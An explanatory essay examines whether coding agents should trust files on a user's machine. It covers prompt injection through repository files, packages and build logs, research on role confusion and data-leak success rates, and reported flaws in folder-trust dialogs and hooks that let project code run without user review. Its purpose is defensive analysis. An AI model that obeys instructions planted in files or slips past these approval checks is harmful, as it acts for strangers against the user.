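# Can coding agents trust the files on a user's own machine?

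## What a coding agent reads on the user's machine

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a programming task. A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and the agent searches the project, changes some code and reruns the tests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run on the developer's own computer. The agent starts in a folder called the workspace, which usually holds a copy of the project.

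Most of what a coding agent reads is local content, which comes from the user's machine and includes source code, documentation, installed packages and the output of commands the agent runs. The user may have written very little of a software project stored there, although the word "local" suggests that the text is theirs, as personal letters or photographs mostly are. Colleagues wrote some of the project, and strangers wrote much more. If one of those strangers is hostile, the agent may follow instructions they left in a file.

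The people who build and use agents need a rule for how far to trust each piece of text. One option is location-based trust, which depends on where the text is stored. Another is provenance-based trust, which depends on the text's provenance, the record of who wrote it, how they made it and what has happened to it since, including who reviewed it.

### The agent loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, opens files and does everything else. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input. The context is all the text the model has when it chooses its next step.

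Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the two work together in Codex. Slightly simplified, the steps are these:

1. The harness puts together a first context from OpenAI's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's settings, any instruction files (files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads as guidance for the agent) and the user's request.
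2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request to read a certain file, say, or to run a certain command.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the output to the end of the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) builds Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose entire loop takes 18 lines of Python. One of those lines stores the result of each tool call for use in later contexts, whether the result is the developer's own code or a file from a stranger.

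The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness must resend the history each time. In Codex, each new context begins with the entire previous one. Text that entered at the second step is therefore still there at the thirtieth, unless the conversation gets so long that Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents on programming tasks. For a dozen setups of recent Claude and GPT models on the same 110 tasks, it reports averages of about 13 to 54 actions per task, of which 23% to 32% were file reads. Multiplying the two figures for each setup gives roughly 4 to 15 file reads per task. This excludes searches and test runs, which also bring text into the context. The developer normally chooses none of these files. Anthropic tells users they don't need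 to say which files to read, because the model will work that out.

### Instructions and data in one stream

This kind of problem has come up before in computer security. Older telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, and people found they could operate the switches by whistling. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that whistling stopped working in the 1980s, when a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types something into a form and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can now reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

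Language models have no separate channel for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the contents of any file the agent has read. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent these attacks as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

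Such an attack is called prompt injection. Text from a third party makes the model act on the third party's wishes instead of the user's. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the applicant. The applicant doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. A coding agent could encounter similar instructions in a project file or in the output of a command.

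Model developers try to draw a boundary inside the single stream by labeling each stretch of text with a role. Bolin gives the order of priority in Codex's first context as system, developer, user, assistant, and other labels mark tool output. Training then teaches the model to give some labels more weight than others.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model uses the labels to tell who is speaking. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, using identical passages of web text under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only what the label changed. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The passages containing the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with correct labels, and 83% with all the labels removed. The model was recognising the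 speaker largely from how the text sounded, and it went by the sound even when the label disagreed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about the speaker to 70% where they found the most.

In another of Ye and colleagues' tests, though, most of the models ignored ordinary injections nearly every time. Still, a model that usually ignores a stranger's instructions may sometimes follow them, unlike a database engine that cannot execute them, and every file the agent opens is another chance for that to happen.

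A failure can do a lot of harm because the harness acts with the user's powers. Anthropic says Claude Code can use the terminal for "any command you could run", subject to the permissions the user has set. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) call this a confused-deputy problem in *Authority Is Not a String*. That is an old security term for a program with high privileges that is tricked into acting for someone with fewer. Here the harness holds the privileges, and the model chooses how to use them after reading text from many different people.

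### How other people's text gets onto the disk

A repository is a project's files together with the history of their changes, which most programmers track with a program called Git. Teams usually store the shared copy on a server run by a company such as GitHub. To work on the project, a developer clones the repository, which copies it from the server to the developer's machine (GitHub, *Cloning a repository*). A single command can put thousands of files on the disk, most of which the developer may never open.

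After that, new text arrives in commits. GitHub's glossary defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. Each has a unique 40-character identifier and usually a short message describing the change. When the developer pulls the latest commits from the server, Git merges colleagues' changes into the files already on disk. Git can also show who last changed each line of a file and when, and in an old project one file may have a dozen authors.

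People outside the team can also add text by opening a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the repository's owners can merge into the project or reject. GitHub calls someone a "collaborator" if the owner has invited them and they can write to the repository directly. A "contributor" is someone without that access who has had a pull request merged. After the merge, each developer's next pull copies the contributor's lines to their disk, among everyone else's. The owners can require an approving review before any merge into the main version of the project, but Git does not record how carefully the reviewer read the changes.

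Most projects also use code from outside the repository. A dependency is a package of reusable code that somebody else has published and the project needs in order to work. For JavaScript projects, a program called npm downloads the dependencies the team chose into a folder named node_modules inside the workspace. It also downloads the packages that those dependencies need, and so on, which other people chose.

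According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, a lockfile lists the exact version of every package, the address npm fetched it from, a cryptographic fingerprint of the download and a flag for any package that has an install script. The team commits the lockfile so that everyone's machine installs the same packages. A matching fingerprint shows that a package is the same one npm recorded when it wrote the lockfile, but not that anyone has ever read the package.

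An install script is a program inside a package that runs when npm installs the package, for instance to compile part of the code. npm used to run dependencies' install scripts by default, but GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that it would stop doing so. Since version 12 came out in July 2026, a dependency's script runs only if the project explicitly allows it, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms. The list of permitted scripts is in a file that the team commits to the repository, so a colleague may have given the permission. Older versions of npm still run the scripts by default. A script that runs can create or rewrite files, and some of the text it leaves may not exist in any repository or package.

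The last item, the build log, is the text that programming tools print while they compile or test a project. The compiler, the test runner, the project's own code and any package that issues a warning can all print to it, and it is often hard to tell which of them printed a given line. Many teams also have a server that builds and tests the project after each commit, and developers can download its log. An agent can hardly work without this text. For example, Anthropic's outline of how Claude Code might fix failing tests begins with running the tests and reading the error output.

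A project's software supply chain is all the people, packages, tools and services that contribute to it. In a sizable project, no one knows everyone in that chain.

### A session with a failing test

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer is working on a web shop written in JavaScript. One test fails because orders of exactly 100 euros don't get the discount they should. The developer starts an agent in the workspace and asks it to fix the test.

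The harness gives the model the developer's private settings from the home folder, AGENTS.md from the workspace, and the request. The agent runs the tests, and the output shows the failed comparison, the function calls that led to the pricing code, and an unrelated warning from a package. The agent then reads the README, to find out how the team organises its tests, and the pricing file. That file calls a currency helper that an outsider contributed last year, and the helper calls a rounding function in an installed package, so the agent reads those too. The error is in the pricing file, where somebody wrote "more than" instead of "at least". The agent changes one line and reruns the tests, which pass.

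| What the agent reads | Where it is stored | Who wrote it | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Typed at the keyboard, then saved in the session's history on the disk | The developer | Nobody else |
| Private settings | The developer's home folder | The developer | Nobody else |
| AGENTS.md | Top folder of the workspace | A teammate | Another teammate, in a pull request |
| README | Top folder of the workspace | Several teammates over the years, and outsiders who corrected small errors | Whoever merged each change |
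| Pricing file | Source folder of the workspace | A colleague | A second colleague |
| Currency helper | Source folder of the workspace | An outside contributor whom nobody on the team has met | The teammate who merged the pull request |
| Rounding package | node_modules, inside the workspace | The package's publisher | Nobody on the team |
| Test output | Produced on the machine a moment ago | The authors of the test, the test runner, the shop's code and any package that printed something | Nobody, since it did not exist before the run |

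Every item in the table is stored on the user's machine, including the request. Claude Code, for example, saves each message and tool result in a plain text file under the user's home folder. Their authors range from the developer to a publisher the team knows only by an account name, and the test output has no single author. The pricing file and the currency helper sit in the same folder and look alike on disk, though a colleague wrote one and a stranger wrote the other.

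A real session might need more rows. For example, Claude Code also loads notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions, and their content could have come from any of the sources above. The rows also differ in how much they affect the agent. AGENTS.md is meant to influence behaviour, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents ran more tests and explored more of the project when they had such a file.

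The private settings are the one case where a file's location matches its author. They are in the home folder, and the developer wrote them. Anthropic relies on this in Claude Code, whose documentation describes the instruction files in that folder as "files you wrote yourself". If one of these files imports text from another file, Claude Code normally loads it without asking, but it asks the user for approval before loading text that a shared project's instruction file imports from outside the workspace. The stated reason is to protect the user from files that other people commit. The concern is who wrote the file, and Claude Code uses the folder to guess that.

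Bouras and colleagues make a similar distinction for their own harness. They trust the request, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with the agent) and the user's private settings, and they distrust everything from the repository or from command output. This rule is cautious and easy to apply, but it puts the pricing file, which one colleague wrote and another reviewed, in the same class as a package that nobody on the team has read.

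An agent nearly always knows where on the machine a text came from, but rarely knows who wrote or reviewed it. If the agent did know the author and the reviewers, would the file's location give it any further reason to trust the text?

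## What "local" does and does not say about a file

That depends on what "local" means, because people use the word for at least five different things. In a project like the web shop, a file can easily have one of these properties and lack the next:

1. The file is on this machine's disk. A PDF manual in the developer's Downloads folder is on the disk, but it isn't in the workspace.
2. The file is inside the workspace. The rounding package in node_modules is inside it, but the package's publisher wrote it, not the user.
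3. The user wrote the file. The developer may have typed a new discount test this morning that no teammate has looked at.
4. The user's team reviewed the file. A colleague's AGENTS.md may have gone through a careful pull request long before a new employee clones the project, and the new employee hasn't yet approved anything in the agent.
5. The user approved the file in a dialog. Coding agents usually ask, when they first start in a folder, whether the user trusts it. A yes can also cover a package that npm downloads a week later, which wasn't even on the disk when the user clicked.

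A file with a local path may not be on the user's own disk, because a folder on a company's file server can also have an ordinary local path. Claude Code has a separate permission check for reads over the network, and Anthropic tells users who want to avoid the prompt to give the shared folder a drive letter or a local folder name first. After that, a file that forty colleagues can edit has a path like any other. Similarly, a path inside the workspace can lead to a file outside it through a symbolic link (a small file that redirects to another location). Claude Code therefore checks both the link and the file it leads to. A rule that permits a read must match both, while a rule that forbids a read need only match one.

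Only two of the five properties, who wrote a file and who reviewed it, concern provenance. The file system records which account owns a file, not who wrote it, and a cloned file belongs to the account that ran the clone. The harness stores the user's answer to a dialog, but that answer is only as reliable as what the user knew at the time. Relying on location is tempting largely because it is the easiest thing to check.

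### The argument for trusting local files

Someone could reply that these distinctions rarely matter, because local files deserve trust whoever wrote them. The argument has three steps:

1. Content gets onto the disk only with the user's permission. The user cloned the repository, installed the packages and ran the build.
2. Anyone who can write to the disk without permission already controls the machine. Such a person can run programs as the user and has no need to leave a message for the agent.
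3. Every local file is therefore either something the user accepted or the work of an attacker who has already won, so suspicion of it adds nothing.

Security engineers often reason that an attacker who can replace a file in a system folder doesn't need another flaw, so vendors usually close reports of flaws that work only after such a replacement. Distrusting local files would also make agents less useful, because an agent may open a dozen files to fix one bug, and a developer who had to vouch for each of them might as well fix the bug by hand.

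Users permit most of what is on their disks, but they do so in bulk when they clone a repository or install packages. Some text arrives without any decision about it. Suppose the web shop's server logs every search that finds nothing, and the developer downloads the log to look into a complaint. Whatever customers typed in those searches is now on the developer's disk.

The permission also covers only storing the file, so a developer who clones a repository hasn't agreed to let the agent follow instructions in its README. OpenAI treats cached web pages similarly. According to its *Config basics*, Codex by default takes web search results from a cache that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to hostile live pages, but users should still treat the results as untrusted. Copying a page to OpenAI's servers or to a laptop doesn't change who wrote it.

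The step from writing to control has a more serious fault, because it confuses two kinds of writing. One is writing to the disk, which takes a program running on the machine with the right privileges. The other is composing text that ends up there. When npm installs the rounding package, npm writes the files, using the developer's account. The publisher chose the contents, but the package's presence alone doesn't let the publisher open any other file on the machine or start a program. An outsider who corrected the spelling in the README has even less power, and so does the customer whose search is in the log. As long as only people and ordinary programs handled such text, the people who wrote it could do very little with it. An agent that might act on what it reads gives them a new way to gain control, so it is a mistake to assume they already had it.

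A better version of the argument is that developers already run the packages they install. When the test suite calls the rounding function, the publisher's code runs with the developer's privileges, so a hostile publisher could do damage without persuading a model of anything. By this reasoning, the agent has no reason to be wary of text from someone whose code the developer runs many times a day.

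For that publisher, the objection is largely right, but it holds only for code that already runs with the same powers as the agent, and much of what an agent reads is not like that. READMEs, comments, changelogs and log lines never run. A project may call only a small part of a package, and npm now blocks the package's install script by default. A reviewer who would reject a suspicious function may also approve a paragraph of documentation with little scrutiny. Even code that does run may have different powers from the agent. For example, a team might run its tests in a container that can't reach the network, while the agent works outside the container and can push to the shared repository.

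The original argument still holds in some cases. If the user typed a file and nobody else can write to its folder, anyone who tampers with it must already be able to run programs as the user, so being suspicious of the file adds very little protection. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its employees' machines and which Anthropic says the user's own settings can't override, are a similar case, provided the operating system lets only administrators write to them. In both cases, the file's location is good evidence of who wrote it because write access is restricted. If the agent already knew the author, the location would add nothing.

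The operating system restricts file access by account, but text from several people can pass through one account. A build script that the developer starts runs under the developer's account and can usually write to the home folder. Claude Code also stores its session history there, so once the agent has read a stranger's README, the developer's private files include a copy of it.

It is hard to infer a file's author from its location, as one of Claude Code's settings files shows. The file, settings.local.json, holds the developer's personal settings for one project and usually sits inside that project. Among other things, it lists actions the agent may take without asking. Anthropic calls it "normally your own file", and Claude Code normally applies its rules without requiring the user to trust the folder. If Git tracks the file, however, it may have come with the repository, even though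 its path is the same, so Claude Code waits to apply its rules until the user trusts the folder.

An untracked file may not be the user's work either. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, takes no trust settings from this file because a build step or a local tool could have written it. Auto mode did use trust settings from the file until version 2.1.207. The product still treats the file as the user's own for ordinary permission rules, but not for these more important settings.

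### How older software treated local files

In the early 2000s most people browsed the web with Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which sorted pages into security zones according to where they came from. Pages opened from the user's own disk belonged to the Local Machine Zone, which had the fewest restrictions, on the assumption that the user or an installed program had put them there. But the browser also stored web content on the disk as people surfed. Attackers looked for ways to get their own pages into the local zone, where those pages could do things that the browser did not allow on websites.

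Before August 2004, Internet Explorer gave a page opened from the disk more privileges than the same page on a website. Microsoft then locked the zone down with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Internet Explorer began blocking scripts in local pages until the user clicked on a warning bar, although the same pages could still run them freely on a website.

Treating every local page as dangerous broke some harmless ones, such as product manuals that came on a CD. The Mark of the Web allowed a finer distinction. It began as a comment that Internet Explorer added to saved web pages, with the address each page had come from, so that the browser could later apply the rules for that address instead of the rules for local files. Windows then extended the idea to all kinds of downloads. The browser or mail program attaches a small hidden record of the zone the file came from. Windows can warn the user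 before running a program with this record, and since 2022 Microsoft Office has by default blocked macros (small programs inside documents) in files that have it.

The Mark of the Web is a simple record of where a file came from, and it stays with the file when the user moves it to another folder. The program that fetches the file has to write the mark, and Git doesn't do so when it clones a repository. Windows therefore has a record that a project came from the internet if a developer downloads it through a browser as a ZIP archive, but not if the developer clones it. A coding agent usually works in a clone, so it could not use the mark to tell a stranger's file from the developer's own. Even if the files were marked, the agent could not use the mark to tell a colleague's code from a stranger's when both came from the same server.

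Git had a similar problem on computers with several users. When someone runs Git in a folder, it looks for a repository there and in the folders above, and reads that repository's settings, which can name programs for Git to run. Another user of the same computer could plant a repository in a shared folder higher up, and Git would run that user's programs under the victim's account. Since version 2.35.2, released in April 2022, Git has refused to use a repository owned by a different account unless the user has listed its folder in the safe.directory setting. Git ignores that setting in the repository's own configuration, because an attacker could otherwise use it to mark a planted repository as safe.

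Claude Code makes a similar check, and doesn't keep the user's personal settings file at the top of a repository that belongs to another account. These checks depend on who owns a folder rather than where it is, which is an improvement on a shared computer. But after an ordinary clone, every file belongs to the account that ran Git, so a stranger's repository passes the check as easily as the developer's own.

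In 2021 Microsoft added Workspace Trust to Visual Studio Code, its widely used code editor. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor asks whether they trust the people who wrote the files in it, and stays in Restricted Mode until they say yes. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* gives the terminal as an example of a restricted feature. Some terminals automatically run code they find in the current folder, so the editor won't open one there until the developer trusts the folder. Asking who wrote the files is better than asking where they are, but the developer's answer applies to the whole folder, whose files may have hundreds of authors.

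Restricted Mode does not limit reading. *Workspace Trust in the Theia IDE*, which describes Eclipse Theia's version of the feature, tells developers they can browse and read as much as they want, because the feature blocks only the parts that could run code. That is sensible when the reader is a person, who can ignore an odd request in a README. Coding agents adopted the folder dialog from editors, but an agent can be exposed to prompt injection just by reading a file.

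### What approving a folder grants

Besides code and documentation, a project folder can contain files meant for the agent itself. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* divides them into several groups. Some define MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools and which the harness may start on the user's machine. Others define hooks, which are commands the harness runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. Instruction files are another group. The folder dialog mainly controls whether the harness uses files like these, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's *Trusted Folders* describe somewhat different arrangements for their agents:

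| Agent | What waits until the user trusts the folder | What happens without that trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The project's rules that let the agent act without asking, and its access to further folders | The project's rules that forbid actions or require a prompt still apply |
| Codex | The project's own settings, hooks and rules | The user's and the system's settings, hooks and rules still load |
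| Gemini CLI | MCP servers, custom commands and the automatic acceptance of tool calls | The agent asks before using any tool |

Anthropic has Claude Code apply a project's restrictive rules immediately because they can only reduce what the agent does. This is better than trusting or distrusting a whole folder, since a stranger gains nothing by adding a rule against deleting files. A user can also let Claude Code read and edit a second folder without most of that folder's settings taking effect.

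Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that once a user had trusted a project, both Codex and Claude Code could run code from it before the user typed anything. Codex could do this through an MCP server, and Claude Code through a project setting that affected which programs the harness started. Datadog Security Labs advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. That is a demanding standard, because people see the trust question while they are trying to do something else. The advice also assumes that the harness waits for an answer, but Check Point Research found a flaw in 2025 that let Codex start a project's MCP servers without prompting the user.

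The wording of the dialog affects what users agree to when they accept. In February 2026, according to PromptArmor, Codex asked users whether they trusted the directory's contents and warned them of a higher risk of prompt injection, but didn't mention that accepting would also load the project's settings and run commands from them. The choices were to continue or quit, so a developer who wanted to work on the project had to accept. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* made a similar complaint about Claude Code, which at the time showed a general "Quick safety check" that didn't mention MCP servers.

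Some dialogs have since become more specific. Claude Code's current one lists the permission rules and extra folders that the project would receive, and when a running session moves to a new folder, it also lists hooks and helper commands. Gemini CLI scans the folder first and, according to Google, shows the user the commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and changed settings it finds. A developer can use such a list to make decisions about configuration. It doesn't help with the README or with 800 packages in node_modules, and no dialog could show all of those readably.

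Approval also remains in force as new commits change the folder's contents, because Claude Code attaches it to the top folder of the repository. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes the maintainer of an open source project who trusts the folder on the first day, which is reasonable because all the code is the maintainer's own. A few months later, strangers are sending pull requests, and the maintainer opens them in the same folder under an approval that is now out of date.

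Approval can cover even more in Bob, IBM's coding agent, where *Workspace trust* offers an option to trust the parent folder and every folder inside it. A developer who keeps all their projects in that folder and chooses this option also approves any repository they later clone there. Claude Code also extends trust to subfolders in some cases, but not to Git repositories nested inside, so a new clone triggers a new trust prompt.

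Codex relies even less on location when deciding whether to run hooks. According to OpenAI, a project's hook runs only if the user has trusted the project and has also reviewed and trusted the hook's exact definition. Codex stores a cryptographic fingerprint of that definition, and if the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. The approval therefore applies to a particular text, wherever it is stored. Datadog Security Labs points out that the fingerprint doesn't cover the scripts the definition refers to, so a hook that runs a script from the repository keeps its approval when someone rewrites the script.

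Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, though most of these are probably for harmless commands. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts of a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects. The prompts were also about single commands, and a question that comes up once per folder might get more attention than the fiftieth question of the day. Users are more critical of some dialogs, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. But a permission prompt shows the whole command, while a folder dialog asks about files the user hasn't seen.

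Claude Code never shows the dialog when a script starts it in non-interactive mode, as teams often do on build servers. For a repository the user didn't write, Anthropic suggests deciding beforehand what it may run, for example by telling Claude Code to load only the user's own settings.

Approval changes little about how a coding agent handles the rest of the text in the folder. According to Claude Code's current documentation, approval applies to settings that change what the harness does, and the dialog doesn't distinguish a colleague's comments from a stranger's. Gemini CLI restricts text slightly more, because without approval it won't automatically load files into the context from folders named in the local settings. Once the agent is working, however, it can open the README like any other file. A user who approves the folder allows the project to configure the agent, but may know no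 more than before about who wrote the README.

### What Claude Code's auto mode trusts by default

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* stated that the classifier trusts only the Git repository the user is working in, unless the user says otherwise. Out of context, this sounds as if the classifier trusts everything in the workspace because of its location.

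The statement comes from a passage about which websites, cloud storage and services count as part of the user's environment, which is meant to stop the agent from leaking data. Pushing a commit to the shop's own repository keeps the code where the team already stores it. Uploading the same code to a storage service the user never mentioned could leak it, so the classifier treats that service as external. The passage is not about whether the agent should believe or obey a file in the repository.

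The current rules are slightly different. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that the classifier trusts the working directory and its remotes, the copies of the repository on servers that Git is set up to connect to. Only remotes that existed when the session began count. Before version 2.1.200, remotes added during the session also counted, so the list of trusted destinations could grow while the agent was working. Users and organisations can add destinations in their own settings. The repository can't, because auto mode doesn't take trust settings from project files, much as Git won't let a repository add itself to the safe.directory list.

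Location also determines which edits need a check. The agent can change most files inside the project without the classifier's approval because, according to the March post, the user can review those edits through version control. Similarly, in March 2026 OpenAI recommended letting Codex write to a folder under version control and only read elsewhere, presumably because Git makes mistakes easier to undo. Both rules depend on whether someone can inspect and reverse the agent's work, which is equally possible in a repository full of strangers' code.

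OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes another use of location in Codex, whose sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace, with the network off by default. The folder works well as a boundary here too, because the operating system can limit what the agent can access regardless of who wrote the files.

Claude Code handles incoming text separately. Reading a file doesn't need the classifier's approval, although the first time the agent uses its file tools outside the working directories in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing it. Another check then scans the result of the read for signs of prompt injection before the model sees it, and adds a warning to the context if something looks suspicious. Anthropic describes this check as applying to file reads, web pages and command output, with no exception for files in the repository, and its August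 announcement lists "file contents" among the external sources it scans. Auto mode therefore treats the web shop's repository as a trusted place to send the team's code, but treats the README in that repository as external content when the agent reads it.

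## Believing a file, obeying it and running it

Auto mode can trust a repository as a place to send code and still distrust the text in it, because these are different kinds of trust. The same goes for a single file. Someone who says that an agent trusts a file could mean any of three things:

1. The agent takes the file as evidence about the project. For example, it reads in the README that the tests are in a certain folder, and looks for them there.
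2. The agent follows the file as an instruction. It reads in AGENTS.md that new code should store prices in cents, and writes its code that way.
3. The agent runs the file as code. It starts the test suite, which calls the rounding function in the installed package.

Believing a file, obeying it and running it can each be reasonable without the other two. The web shop's log of failed searches is good evidence of what customers typed, but the agent shouldn't take orders from a customer, and the log contains no code to run. A file can be useful evidence even when its author is hostile. An agent checking a suspicious package has to read it closely, and hidden instructions are among the things it is looking for.

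If the developer's private settings specify British spelling in comments, the agent should comply, even though the setting contains no information about how the shop works and nothing to run. A rule can also stay in force when the reason given for it is wrong. Suppose AGENTS.md limits prices to two decimal places because the accounting system can't handle more, and the team has since replaced that system. The agent can point this out, but the team decides whether to change the rule.

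The agent in the earlier session ran the pricing code because a test had shown that something was wrong with it. It did so without believing the discount rule was right or taking instructions from the file. Security researchers even run programs they know to be malicious, on isolated machines where they can do little harm.

Believing a file, obeying it and running it each need a different check. The agent can compare a claim about the project with the project itself, for example by looking in the folder where the tests are supposed to be. Whether it should obey a file depends instead on whether the file has the authority to give it instructions. Before running code, the agent mainly needs to know what the program could do with the permissions it would have.

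In practice, one kind of trust often leads to another. For instance, following an install step means running code. A false statement can also have the same effect as an instruction. If the README wrongly lists a certain package as required for the tests, the agent may install it because the user wants the tests to pass. So even an agent that never follows instructions in files could end up doing what a stranger wanted.

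### Authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) gave a detailed account of authority in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its "chain of command" has six levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: further rules from OpenAI, some of which it sends in system messages.
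3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application on top of the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application. In the web shop example this is the programmer at the keyboard.
5. Guideline: OpenAI's weaker defaults, which the model can set aside when the context suggests it.
6. No authority: tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text in any message.

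To decide what to do, the model first gathers the instructions in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like a mistake. When the agent opens a file, the contents arrive as tool output. OpenAI wants the model to treat any instructions in that output as information, unless an instruction with authority tells it to follow them.

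A coding agent that applied this default strictly would ignore all the text in a repository, so it couldn't learn how to build the project, which tests to run or which folders to leave alone. But giving files the same authority as the user would be worse. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so instructions in the last text the agent read would override earlier ones, including the user's request. In the web shop session, the last file the agent opened before the fix was the rounding package, so its publisher could have redirected the work.

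OpenAI's solution is delegation, in which someone with authority passes part of it to a text. In one example from the Spec, a developer gives a customer service bot a customer's communication preferences, to be used for style only. The preferences include a certain closing phrase and an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The bot should use the phrase and refuse the discount.

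With coding agents the delegation is usually implicit. When a user asks for a new feature, OpenAI expects the model to act in line with "AGENTS or README files as well as relevant code comments". It also warns that tool output can contain irrelevant or malicious instructions that the user wouldn't want followed. OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and prominently state what it assumed.

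To choose between these responses, the model should consider which tool call produced the text and how much the user probably knows about and controls that text. OpenAI's example is that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, while a random web page deserves no trust. Both files are local, so being on the user's machine evidently isn't enough to make a file trustworthy. The folder is a clue to what the user knows and controls, but it can be misleading. If the user cloned a repository from a stranger five minutes ago, its AGENTS.md is in the current directory, but the user has probably never seen it.

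OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned it as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal.

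The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a section on context, which includes files, tool results, memories and earlier conversations. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. One of the section's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A coding agent could likewise ask before running an install step that has changed since it was last run.

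A team's AGENTS.md is good evidence of how a user on that team wants the work done, because the user works by the team's rules. The agent can follow the file for that reason, and all the authority remains with the user. A stranger's text is rarely good evidence of what the user wants, however firmly it is worded.

### How agents load instruction files

Harnesses make some of these decisions before the model reads anything. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex collects its instruction files once, at the start of a run. It takes the user's own file from the home folder, then at most one file from each folder on the path from the top of the project down to the folder where the user started Codex. It joins them in that order, up to a default limit of 32 KiB. Files nearer to the starting folder override earlier ones because they come later in the text.

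Bolin describes how Codex then puts this text in a message labeled as the user's. If the model had opened the same AGENTS.md with a tool call, the contents would have arrived as tool output, with no authority of their own. The harness in effect gives the file the user's authority because of its name and folder, without any judgment by the model. This may matter more since October 2026, when OpenAI moved the Spec's principle on side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly waive the principle. A file that carries the user's label might be able to waive it too.

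Other agents have somewhat different rules. Galstian (2026), in *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md*, found that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md, so a team that uses both names needs one file to import the other. Nous Research, which makes an agent called Hermes, and Snowflake's *Instruction files* describe two further arrangements:

| Agent | Instruction files it loads | What takes precedence |
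|---|---|---|
| Codex | The user's own file, then files from the top of the project down to the starting folder | The file nearest to the starting folder |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md files, including nested ones | It joins the files together, as Codex does |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | AGENTS.md files anywhere in the repository | The nearest file |
| Hermes | AGENTS.md files from the top of the repository down to the working folder | The deepest file |
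| Snowflake's agent | Files from the workspace, the user and the active profile | The workspace's files |

The rule that the nearest file wins comes from the AGENTS.md format. According to Mintlify, a company that hosts documentation, the AGENTS.md file closest to the code the agent is editing takes precedence over the others, and the user's chat messages take precedence over all of them. Mintlify says Codex works this way too, but according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex stops looking for these files at the folder where it started, even if it later edits code several folders further down.

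The nearest-file rule works well among colleagues. In OpenAI's example, the payments team has its own test command and doesn't want anyone to replace an access key without telling the security channel. That team probably knows best how to test payments. But the rule selects the most specific instructions no matter who wrote the file. The most specific file deserves the most authority only if every instruction file was written by people with a legitimate say in the project.

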